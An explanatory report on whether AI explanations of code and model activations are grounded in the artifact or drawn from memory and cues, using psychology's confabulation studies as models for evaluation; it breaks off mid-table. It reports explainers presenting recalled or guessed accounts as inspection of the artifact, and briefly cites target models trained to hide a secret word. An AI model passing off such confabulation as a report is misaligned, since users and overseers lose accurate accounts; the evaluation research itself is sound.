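# Telling whether an AI's explanation comes from the thing explained or from prior knowledge

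## What it means for an explanation to come from the artifact

Programmers and researchers increasingly ask AI models to explain what a piece of code does, what one component inside another AI model contributes, or why a model answered as it did. In this report, the *artifact* is the particular program or model being explained, and the *explainer* is the AI model that writes the explanation, either alone or as an agent with tools. When the artifact is itself an AI model, it is called the *target model*. The explainer learned a great deal in training about programs and models in general. Its *prior knowledge* is whatever it could say without examining the artifact. This is often enough for a correct explanation, so whether an explanation is correct is a separate question from whether it came from the artifact.

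Suppose a programmer pastes a function named `binary_search` into a chat window and asks what it does. The AI answers that the function looks for a value in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle element and discarding the half that cannot contain the value. This is correct, but it is also the standard textbook description, which a student could give after seeing only the function's name. The wording doesn't show whether the AI worked through the loop or only read the name.

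Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, recorded a real case much like this one. They gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, a method called `get_min`. The method returns the first element of a heap, a data structure that here keeps its smallest element at the front. GPT-4 wrote that the method returns the smallest element. Then they changed one index so that the method returned the last element, and asked again in a fresh session. GPT-4 gave the same description, which was now wrong.

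### Three routes to a correct explanation

An explainer can examine the artifact by following or running the code if it is a program, or by measuring what happens inside if it is a target model.

An explainer can also recall a published account. Famous algorithms have thousands of descriptions online, and some much-studied AI models have published analyses too. *Contamination* means that the explainer's training data contains the artifact or a published explanation of it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.1 could recite one well-known analysis from memory.

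A model can also guess from cues such as names, comments, the surrounding project and the phrasing of the question. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) measured how much names contribute by replacing them with uninformative ones without changing the program's behaviour. With the original names, GPT-4o recognised one program as a game of Minesweeper. Without them, it described grid updates line by line and never mentioned the game. On a benchmark of realistic classes, GPT-4o's summary score fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and DeepSeek V3's fell from 87.7 to 76.7. On solutions to programming-contest problems, where most variable names are only a letter or two anyway, score changes across the four models tested ranged from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 0.7.

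The drop shows that part of a good summary can rest on the names in the code rather than on its logic. This doesn't mean the explainers did anything improper. Names convey the programmer's intent, and a human reader would also fail to recognize Minesweeper without them.

Real explanations draw on both the artifact and prior knowledge, sometimes within a sentence. Khatib and colleagues altered a merge sort, an algorithm that splits a list in two and sorts each half, so that it divided the length by 3. GPT-4 objected that the code used 3 where it should have used 2. It could only have got the 3 from the code and the 2 from knowing how merge sort normally works. Haklay and colleagues found a similar mixture in the analysis that Claude could recite, when they blended Claude's experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy held up until noise made up about 70% of the blend, then dropped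 substantially. Claude was evidently using the results even though it had the published answer available. Its accuracy may have held up before the drop because memory filled the gaps, or because the real pattern was still detectable through the noise.

### A definition, claim by claim

A claim in an explanation is *artifact-grounded* if changing only the aspect of the artifact that the claim describes would have changed what the explainer said. An explanation is grounded to the extent that its claims are.

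Applying this to `get_min` means changing only the index and keeping the name, the surrounding class and the prompt fixed. GPT-4's claim stayed the same, so it was not grounded, at least with respect to that change. The edited method is a *counterfactual artifact*, meaning an altered artifact whose correct explanation differs from what prior knowledge or surface cues suggest.

The definition borrows from the theory of knowledge. Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a person knows a proposition P by some method only if, were P false, the person would not believe P by that method. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives the condition in symbols as

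¬P □→ ¬B(P),

where the box-arrow means "if the first were so, the second would be so" and B(P) means that the person believes P. A belief that is true by accident fails the test. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *philosophical explanations* puts the point, some nearby possible situation exists in which P is false and the person believes it anyway. The altered `get_min` is such a situation, built on purpose. Grounding asks for less than Nozick did, though. Knowledge has to be true, while an explainer can misread evidence that it really did consult.

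An explanation that comes from the artifact must depend on it in the respect that the claim is about. If `binary_search` is renamed to `merge_sort`, an explainer that goes by names will change its answer. That answer depends on the artifact, but only on the function's name, while the claim is about its loop. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives a purer example, invented for a different purpose. A tool is supposed to highlight the words that drove a model's decision, but it highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. People using the tool make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation warns them not to trust the model. Yet the highlights depend only on whether the model is right, not on which words mattered to its decision.

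Grounding can vary even within one line of code. The merge sort in Khatib and colleagues' test begins by checking `len(arr) > 1`. When they changed the 1 to a 2, GPT-4 reported a check for a length greater than 2. When they instead reversed the comparison, giving `len(arr) < 1`, GPT-4 still reported a check for a length greater than 1. An explanation is therefore grounded only with respect to particular changes, and a careful evaluator will name them. Under this definition, omitting a detail does not make an explanation ungrounded. In another test, the researchers deleted a return value that neither of GPT-4's summaries had mentioned. Those summaries were too vague to reflect the change, which is a defect, but they contained no claim about the return value that could be grounded or ungrounded.

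### Why accuracy cannot settle origin

Grounding and truth vary independently, so there are four combinations.

| | True of the artifact | False or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | Khatib and colleagues change a 1 to a 2 in `merge_sort`, and GPT-4's description changes to match | Researchers experiment on a model component and label it a "previous-token head"; in a wider sample the label fits 42% of cases |
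| **Not grounded** | GPT-4 writes that the original `get_min` returns the smallest element | GPT-4 writes the same of the altered `get_min` |

Human researchers wrote the label in the top right after studying an attention head, a component that lets a language model draw on earlier words in a text. They described this head, in the small model Pythia-160M, as attending to the previous token (a word or piece of a word). Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Although the label came from studying the model, it is at best half true as a general description.

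The bottom row matters most to evaluators. The same claim, produced in the same way, can fall in the left cell or the right depending on what somebody did to the code. A grader who compares explanations with the truth learns a claim's column but not its row. If all the test artifacts are ordinary, ungrounded claims will accumulate in the left column, and the explainer will look excellent. Philosophers treat such cases as luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes Bertrand Russell asking in 1912 whether we ever know anything or "merely sometimes by good luck believe what is true". "Luck" is a slightly harsh word for guesses that are good because most functions do what their names suggest, but whether those guesses are right still depends on circumstances.

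### Plausibility, faithfulness and another "grounding"

Researchers in interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside, distinguish two qualities of an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg define *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a persuasive explanation unrelated to how the model reached it. They also argue that people's opinions of an explanation can measure only its plausibility, since anyone who could tell whether it was faithful would not need it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that research on language models has favoured plausibility, and that training on human feedback may make explanations less faithful.

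Grounding differs from plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, and an explanation from memory can be as plausible as one from inspection, or more so. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches a model's reasoning. If an explainer recites a correct published analysis of a model, its explanation is faithful but not grounded, because it would have recited the same analysis even if someone had changed how the model works. Grounding also applies to things that don't reason, such as a sorting function, while faithfulness does not.

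*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness to the input as a separate kind of faithfulness, meaning how closely an output reflects what the user supplied. This is closer to grounding but not quite the same, because a summary of `binary_search` can agree with the supplied code in every detail without having depended on it. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

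*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) uses "grounded" in a competing sense, for an explanation that describes a mechanism matching observable changes. This definition tests whether an explanation is true, so it would sort explanations by the columns of the table above.

### The explainers

Code explainers, the simplest kind, receive source code and a request such as "Explain the following code snippet in plain English", the prompt Khatib and colleagues used. The code usually includes names and comments, so the explanation can draw on those, on the code's logic, or on prior knowledge.

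A one-pass labeller is a language model that describes the components of a target model. A researcher runs a fixed set of measurements, such as collecting the texts on which a component is most active, and the labeller reads the results once and writes a label. It cannot get more evidence if the results are ambiguous.

Haklay and colleagues built an agent that proposes several hypotheses about a component, designs tests, reads the results and revises, averaging about 14 tool calls per component. But an agent can run tests and still write down what it already believed, so a long record of experiments doesn't prove that its explanation came from examining the component.

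*Verbalizers* take in a target model's *activations*, the lists of numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input, and describe them in words. Several designs recur in the literature:

- Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model as it processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and lets the model finish the sentence. When the verbalizer is a copy of the target model, this requires no training.
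- LatentQA trains a language model on questions and answers about activations, so that a user can put new questions to it.
- Activation oracles, which Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, introduced, extend LatentQA with more varied training, including yes-or-no classification and predicting the text just before or after an activation.
- Natural language autoencoders come from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and a second model tries to recover the activation from that description alone, which supplies the training signal.

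The origin of an explanation is harder to establish with verbalizers because two models are involved. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) point out that a verbalizer's answer may reflect knowledge stored in the target model, the text the target was processing, or knowledge stored in the verbalizer itself. They call information "privileged" if one can get it by inspecting the target's internals but not by simply prompting the target. They worry about a shortcut called *text inversion*, in which the verbalizer recovers the nearby input text from the activations and bases its answer on that text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls text inversion the usual objection to any method that describes activations in natural language.

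Verbalizers also show why grounding has to be checked claim by claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that an autoencoder given a passage about a historical dynasty may get the theme right but name a particular king whom the passage never mentions. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four publicly released autoencoders and found that the source text didn't support, or contradicted, over three quarters of the claims in their explanations. Yet a second AI model that saw only the explanations could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) offer a reason to expect this: a description can carry enough information to identify an internal state while being wrong about what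 that state does.

### Why origin matters

People mostly want explanations of code they inherited, programs that misbehave, and models that someone else has fine-tuned (trained further) for a purpose they may not have disclosed, rather than of a textbook binary search. In these cases the artifact is new, altered or deliberately unusual, so prior knowledge is least likely to fit it.

Li and colleagues demonstrated the failure by fine-tuning target models on biographies of invented people, then having verbalizers answer questions about those people from the targets' activations. When the invented facts followed the stereotypes that a name suggests, a verbalizer trained on LatentQA data gave the right country of origin 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, it scored 3%. When they made up the people and the facts from scratch, it scored zero on all six kinds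 of fact. The targets had learned their new facts, but for targets trained on shuffled facts, the verbalizer's answers agreed better with the original stereotyped facts than with the ones the target had learned.

Later verbalizers recover some real information from altered models, but their success rates are low. Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracle on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. When Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the invented-people test, with shuffled facts, oracles for open models reached about 14%. The oracles also tend to answer even when they have little evidence, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty.

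Code explainers have improved much faster. Khatib and colleagues made 150 small edits to short human-written programs. GPT-4's summaries reflected 49.3% of the edits, and the later GPT-5.2's reflected 85.3%. Newer models presumably do better. How much of an explanation is grounded depends on the explainer and the kind of artifact, so old measurements should not be used in place of new ones.

An explanation's origin adds nothing if someone has independently confirmed that the explanation is right and will use it only once. Plato raised a similar point about knowledge, observing that a traveller with a true opinion about the road to Larissa arrives just as surely as one who knows the way.

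Someone who asks for an explanation usually does not yet know whether it is right, and has to judge it by how well the explainer did elsewhere. Success on familiar artifacts is a reason to trust the explainer on an unfamiliar one only if it succeeded by examining them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* describes Plato's answer to why knowledge is better than true belief. Knowledge is "tied down" to the truth, so a traveller who has it is less likely to lose it when the road seems to turn the wrong way. In software, the artifact itself can change. If someone edits a function and asks for a new explanation, an explainer that does not examine the code repeats the old one.

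An explainer still needs prior knowledge to recognize that a merge sort dividing by 3 has a bug. GPT-5.2 flagged the code as faulty in more than 48% of the edits it caught. The problem is *confabulation*, in which an explainer presents an account it produced from other sources as a report of the artifact. Confabulation implies no intent to deceive, and a confabulated account may happen to be true.

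## How psychologists detect human confabulation

People confabulate even about why they just did something. Someone who says they bought a coat because it was warm may be remembering the decision or applying the general knowledge that people buy coats for warmth, and they would give the same explanation either way. Here the person is the explainer and their own decision is the artifact. Psychologists could not observe the decision directly, so they designed situations in which memory and general knowledge would lead to different answers.

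### Comparing people's reasons with an outsider's guesses

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality, and why. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, almost everyone denied it.

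In one study by Nisbett and Wilson, 81 students memorized word pairs, some of them chosen to bring a particular word to mind later. The researchers expected students who had learned "ocean-moon" to be more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the target words, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. The study identifies a cause that the students left out, but it doesn't show where their stated reasons came from. Nisbett and Wilson investigated that in other studies by comparing participants with observers.

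The researchers then described the study to people who had not taken part, and asked how likely each word pair was to affect each answer. These observers' guesses correlated positively with the participants' reports. Both the guesses and the reports correlated slightly negatively with the word pairs' real effects.

The observers had only a description of the situation and no decision to remember, yet they gave much the same account as the participants. A theory that both groups already held is enough to explain this. The mistakes they shared are the most telling, because people with good evidence would agree on the right answers, so agreement on wrong ones points to a common source other than the facts.

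Nisbett and Wilson also report an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows that produced both accurate and inaccurate reports. Participants read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five facts in it, such as whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Observers did not see the file and only answered questions such as how someone's attractiveness would affect their liking for that person. The true effect of a fact was the average rating with it minus the average rating without it. The table gives correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

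| Rating | Participants' reports and observers' guesses | Participants' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

The participants' accuracy on the intelligence rating doesn't show insight into their own judgement, because observers who had never seen the file made guesses that correlated .98 with the true effects. People in one culture largely agree on what makes someone seem intelligent, and on this rating their shared theory was correct.

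Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter criterion of awareness. A report counts as evidence of inner access only if it is more accurate than the guesses of observers who have a general description. If A stands for accuracy, the quantity of interest is

A(self) − A(observer),

and A(self) alone says little. An evaluator of AI explanations can adopt the same rule and score an explainer by its margin over someone who has everything except the artifact. The next section does this by withholding the artifact from the explainer itself.

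### Objections to the observer comparison

Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their claim in a form no result could refute. The observer criterion partly answers this, since participants who beat the observers would count against the claim. Smith and Miller's statistical complaint is harder to dismiss. They argued that several studies used inappropriate tests, and when they reanalyzed the Nisbett and Bellows data, they found clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes.

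The correlations in the table are limited because they compare group averages. With five facts per rating, each correlation presumably rests on only five pairs of numbers. Averaging also keeps what people have in common and cancels out individual differences, which is where private knowledge would show up.

Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, objected that using the similarity between participants and observers as evidence confounds the test. In the intelligence row, for example, a participant who really looked inward and an observer with a good theory would both be right, and so would agree. A zero margin therefore means that the test found no evidence of access, but it doesn't prove that there was none.

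Other critics dispute what the stocking study expected people to know. *Unconscious influences on decision making*, a 2014 review by Newell and Shanks, develops an argument that it credits to Smith and Miller. Shoppers usually examine items from left to right. If they prefer each pair that is no worse than the one before, they will end up choosing the right-most of several identical pairs. They are then choosing by quality, and position matters only because it sets the order of inspection. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice. *Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 article on the stocking case, likewise argues that researchers have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target for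 introspection.

The same ambiguity arises with code. A loop might go through a list and keep the current item whenever its quality is at least equal to the best so far. If all the items are equally good, it returns the last one. "It picks the highest-quality item" is a fair though incomplete description, but a grader whose answer key listed "position" would mark it wrong. An evaluator has to decide which cause the question is about before marking explanations.

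When and how psychologists ask the question also matters. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report what they are attending to while they work on a task, but that asking them later why they did something invites them to infer an answer. On this view, Nisbett and Wilson had asked the kind of question most likely to produce theories. They had already conceded part of this, writing that their studies could not show that people are never accurate, only that whatever introspective access people have is not enough for accurate answers seconds or minutes later.

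### When people do know why they chose

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with methods that address several of these complaints. Each participant made 100 choices between two options, either homes to rent or films to watch, that differed on nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. The researchers fitted a mathematical model to each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person had put on each attribute, then compared the estimates with the weights the person reported.

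The correlation for an average participant was .80 and .86 in two studies of homes, and .57 in the study of films. Some of this was easy to achieve, because about half the participants in the home studies had used a single attribute and most of them could name it. Without the participants who used a single attribute, the correlations were still .75, .82 and .52. Participants were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Those who had used a given shortcut, such as considering only one attribute, were about twice as likely to report it as those who had not used it.

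Morris and colleagues also gave observers a better chance of guessing correctly than Nisbett and Wilson did. Their observers saw all of a participant's choices and earned money for accurate guesses about that person's weights. The participants were still more accurate about themselves, so they were not relying only on common knowledge about what renters want or on inferences from their own choices. An AI evaluator should likewise give the observer every source of information except the one under test.

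These results are compatible with the older ones. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes people were deliberately weighing and had in front of them. Nisbett and Wilson picked influences they expected people to miss, although they admitted they were no better than their participants at predicting which influences would work. How much people know about their reasons seems to depend on the kind of cause. A test with only plausible causes can't distinguish knowledge from theory, so a test of an explainer needs implausible causes too.

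### Swapping the chosen photograph

Observer comparisons test for confabulation across a group. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, set out to detect it in individuals. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. For three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

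Of 354 swapped trials, participants noticed 46 (13%) at once. Detection rose to at most 26% when the researchers also counted what participants said in interviews afterwards. The similarity of the two faces made no difference. Participants with unlimited time to decide did somewhat better, but even with dissimilar faces they noticed no more than 27% of swaps immediately. The researchers called the effect *choice blindness*. When they described such a trick to the participants who had missed every swap, 84% said they would have noticed it.

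Most participants then explained a choice they had not made. Some gave reasons that could apply only to the wrong face, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so these reasons were certainly confabulated. A few gave reasons that fitted only the original face, such as the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding, and these must have come from the original choice. Many other reasons, such as a nice face, fitted either photograph and could not be classified by their content. An evaluator who alters an artifact should likewise score only the claims that are true of one version and false of the other.

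Applying this design to code requires care, because the photograph study and the code test count opposite results as failures. Johansson and colleagues changed a cue, the photograph, but not the artifact being explained, which was a decision the participant had already made. A good explanation should have stayed the same, but people changed theirs to fit the new picture. Khatib and colleagues changed the artifact, the `get_min` method, and kept the cues. A good explanation should have changed, but GPT-4 repeated its earlier description. Both tests are useful for evaluating AI explainers, and later sections use both.

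Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) observed in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article was widely cited but had not led to a research programme. They proposed using choice blindness to continue the work. In their new experiment, with 80 participants, the detection rate was 27.5%.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, suspected that people knew more than this procedure revealed. They repeated the experiment with 30 people and added a long interview after one of the three swapped choices. While the photograph lay face down, an interviewer helped the participant recall making the choice by asking what they had looked at first and what happened next, but never why they chose as they did. Participants detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) after these interviews, compared with 16 of 48 (33%)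 after the ordinary question.

The gap is large, but the interviewer knew which photographs had been swapped. The researchers defended this as faithful to the original experiment and checked their transcripts for hints about the faces. The interviews also lasted at least 17 minutes, compared with a minute or less for ordinary reports, and participants spent that time rehearsing the original face before they saw the substitute. Noticing a swap shows only that someone remembers *which* face they chose, and they could still be wrong about why they chose it. The study does establish that a failure under one way of asking doesn't mean the information is missing. An evaluator should therefore try several prompts before concluding that an explainer cannot describe an artifact.

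### Asking about what the speaker cannot know

In the photograph study, the experimenter knew what the participant had chosen but not what the participant could remember. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux removed that uncertainty in the 1970s by working with a patient known as P.S. Surgeons had treated his epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of fibres connecting the two hemispheres of his brain. In such patients, a picture flashed to one side of the visual field reaches only the opposite hemisphere, and usually only the left hemisphere can speak.

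Gazzaniga and LeDoux flashed a chicken claw to P.S.'s left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, then asked him to pick related pictures. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that one needs a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left hemisphere, which produced this answer, had seen the left hand point to the shovel and supplied a reason without having seen the snow.

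In split-brain studies, one answer is enough to detect confabulation, without averages or observers, because the experimenter knows what information the speaker lacked. The evidence comes from very few people, all with a history of severe epilepsy. One hemisphere can also sometimes cue the other through visible movements, so experimenters need to check that the information was actually blocked. With an AI agent, the record of its tool calls shows which files it opened. If it describes the contents of an unopened file in detail, the description came from somewhere else. It may still be a reasonable inference from how other files use that one, but the agent should present it as an inference.

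Clinicians use a similar idea with patients whose memory is damaged. The neurologist Gianfranco Dalla Barba's Confabulation Battery mixes ordinary questions with ones that a healthy person would answer with "I don't know", such as what Marilyn Monroe's father did for a living or what the patient did on 13 March 1985. Dalla Barba and Caroline Decaix (2009) described a man with probable Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder often linked to heavy drinking, who gave specific answers to questions about remote dates like that one.

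The examiner doesn't have to find out what happened on that day in 1985, since almost any definite answer is suspect. This makes it easy to write such questions for AI explainers too. An evaluator can ask what a function's third argument does when the function takes only two, or how a program handles a case that the supplied code doesn't cover. An explainer that always says it doesn't know would get full marks on these questions, so the evaluator has to mix in questions that have answers, as clinicians do.

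### Judging an account by how it sounds

Detecting confabulation would be simpler if confabulated accounts sounded different from real ones. In *Reality Monitoring* (1981), Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed that people use such differences to tell their own memories of real events from memories of imagined ones. Memories of real events tend to include more sensory detail and information about time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to include more traces of the mental work that produced them.

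These are differences between averages, so they are a poor guide to single cases. Suppose the amount of sensory detail follows a bell curve for each kind of memory, and the two averages lie half a standard deviation apart. If both kinds are equally common, the best possible cut-off sorts 60% of memories correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Jonathan Schooler, Delia Gerhard and Elizabeth Loftus (1986) tested the idea by comparing descriptions of a road sign from people who had seen it and people who remembered it only because it had been suggested to them. Descriptions of the suggested sign were longer and more hedged, with less sensory detail, but readers could tell the two kinds apart only a little better than chance.

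The photograph study found even fewer signs of confabulation. Johansson and colleagues had raters score the reasons without telling them which ones followed a swap. Reasons for real and swapped choices were about equally long and did not differ in certainty, detail or emotion. The one reliable difference was that people questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but they did so in only 5% of those reports.

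Fluency, confidence and detail are therefore weak evidence about where an explanation came from. They are probably even weaker for AI explainers, because a language model can add more hedges or line numbers on request, whether or not it has looked at the code.

### Using one AI model as the observer of another

Researchers have used Nisbett and Wilson's observer comparison to test claims that AI models know things about themselves. One model explains itself, and a second model acts as the observer.

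In *Looking Inward*, Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict facts about their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the answer or whether it would favour a short-term option. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour and another to predict the first model's behaviour from records of it. Llama 3 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model overall, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour by further training, its predictions about itself tended to follow the change. The advantage of models in predicting themselves did not extend to harder tasks, such as predicting properties of a long story.

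Beating an observer in this way shows that a model has information about *what* it will do, but not necessarily about *why* it will do it. The model could get this information by partly working out its answer and reading off the relevant property, much as a person can say which flat they would choose by imagining the choice.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald used a better-matched observer and found no sign of privileged access. They tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. They compared each model's answers to direct questions, such as which of two sentences is grammatical, with the probabilities it assigned to the sentences themselves. A model's answers matched its own probabilities to some extent, but they matched the probabilities of very similar models just as well.

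The two results don't flatly contradict each other. Binder's group trained models to predict themselves, while Song's group only prompted them, and the tasks were different. But the choice of observer clearly matters. An observer that differs greatly from the target may lose because it is unfamiliar with the target's habits. One way to reduce this problem is to have two models predict both themselves and each other. Write a₁₂ for model 1's accuracy at predicting model 2, and so on. If each accuracy is the sum of the predictor's general skill, how predictable the target is, and a bonus *s* for predicting oneself, then

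a₁₁ + a₂₂ − a₁₂ − a₂₁ = 2*s*.

The formula cancels out differences in how well each model predicts and how predictable each model is, leaving only the self-knowledge bonus. In an invented example, model 1 scores 60% predicting itself and 60% predicting model 2, while model 2 scores 70% predicting itself and 50% predicting model 1. The models average 65% on themselves and 55% on each other, so the bonus is 10 percentage points. Every model resembles itself most, so the formula can't separate inner access from resemblance. Song's group therefore used nearly identical models as observers.

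Later work has moved from predicting behaviour to describing mechanisms. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li, Carl Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what their internal features represent and which parts of an input affected an output. Models generally explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the other model was more capable. In *Self-Interpretability*, Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues (2025) adapted a method Morris had used with people. They trained GPT-4o models to make choices using randomly generated weights for attributes, then asked the models what weights they used, and the reports were partly accurate. Because the weights were random, neither the models nor an observer could have inferred them from general knowledge of what buyers want.

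### What an AI explainer allows that a person does not

Researchers cannot return a person to an earlier state, and much of the ingenuity in the human studies went into working around this limit. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare separate groups because a person can read a file for the first time only once. Johansson and colleagues could swap only a few photographs because a participant who catches one swap starts to watch for others. According to Petitmengin and colleagues, when Johansson's team discarded all trials after a participant's first detection, the total detection rate fell from 26% to about 20%.

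An evaluator can give an AI explainer the original artifact, clear the session and then give it the altered one. On every item, the same model can serve as the participant, with the code, and as the observer, without it, so the comparison no longer depends on group averages. If no memory carries over between sessions, the explainer also cannot learn from earlier items that artifacts are being altered. With open models, researchers can also alter the activations, which has no practical equivalent in a study of shoppers.

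Other differences between people and AI models make the evaluator's job harder. Human observers share a culture with the participants, but they have not read an analysis of the participant's particular decision. Contamination can expose both an AI explainer and an AI observer to the same published account, so their agreement on a correct explanation is weak evidence that either examined anything. Some explainers will also have been trained on descriptions of these experiments, and may recognize a swapped photograph or a row of identical stockings as part of a known test.

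Rerunning an AI explainer also reveals random variation that a study of single choices cannot measure. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so two explanations of the same function can differ. If an explainer changes its account of an unedited function in 15% of reruns, then a change in 15% of cases after an edit is no evidence that the edit affected the explanation. The evaluator has to measure this background rate before attributing any change to the edit.

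## Running the explainer without the artifact

The cheapest test of an explainer is to ask it the same questions again with the artifact withheld. Its score without the artifact is the *no-artifact baseline*, and the result to report is the margin

A(with artifact) − A(without artifact),

where A is accuracy. This is the observer comparison from the studies of human confabulation, with the explainer serving as its own observer. Suppose an AI model describes 97 of 100 functions correctly when it has the code and 95 when it has only their names. The score of 97 is then very weak evidence that it reads code.

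People who build language and vision benchmarks have run this check for years and call it a *partial-input baseline*. In 2017, Yash Goyal and colleagues found that in a popular collection of questions about photographs, answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time, without looking at the picture. To fix their benchmark, they paired each question with two similar pictures that needed different answers, so that no fixed guess could be right for both. In 2018, Divyansh Kaushik and Zachary Lipton gave reading-comprehension systems the passage but not the question. On 14 of the 20 tasks in one benchmark, the systems still got more than half the answers right.

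### What to supply in the artifact's place

| Supplied instead | Example | Where correct answers could then come from |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "What does `get_min` return?" with no code | The question and general knowledge |
| Only the input text | The passage a target model was reading, without its activations | Anything a reader of the passage could work out |
| An unrelated artifact | Activations from a different passage | The question, or clues in the answer options |
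| A matched but wrong artifact | A model trained the same way to hide a different secret | The explainer's habits with artifacts of this kind |

The simplest option is to supply no artifact, but an explainer that always had one during training may refuse or produce nonsense without it. That lowers the baseline for a reason that has nothing to do with what the explainer knows. Supplying an unrelated artifact instead keeps the prompt in its usual form.

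Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used this kind of control. An AI judge had to pick the true account of a conversation from a line-up in which the other accounts had one or two claims altered. Such a line-up can give itself away, for instance if the altered accounts read awkwardly, so Denamganaï first measured the judge's score *f* with evidence shuffled in from other conversations. If the judge scores *s* with the right evidence, its gain is

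(*s* − *f*) / (1 − *f*),

the share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the evidence closes. Judges who read the transcript gained 92% to 100%. Judges who read a natural language autoencoder's description of the target's activations gained 12% for one target model and about 25% for another.

A matched but wrong artifact catches habits that the other controls can miss. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests models that each have a different secret word, and counts how often a description of one model contains another model's word. Most of these false hits were rare, but for one family of target models, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with some other secret. A verbalizer with that habit will seem very accurate on the model whose secret is "book".

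### Text alone on a fact-retrieval benchmark

Li and colleagues applied the input-text control to six tasks that earlier researchers had used to show that verbalizers work. In each task, the target model reads a short text that mentions, for example, a country, and the verbalizer has to use the target's activations to supply a related fact, such as the country's currency. The other tasks ask for a dish's country, an athlete's position or sport, a product's maker and a star's constellation. The verbalizer was a copy of the target model. For the control, Li and colleagues gave the same model the text and the question in an ordinary prompt, without the activations. An answer counted as correct if it appeared within the first 20 tokens. The table gives average accuracy over the six tasks.

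| Method | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer tuned on LatentQA data, with activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, with activations | 0.38 | 0.27 |
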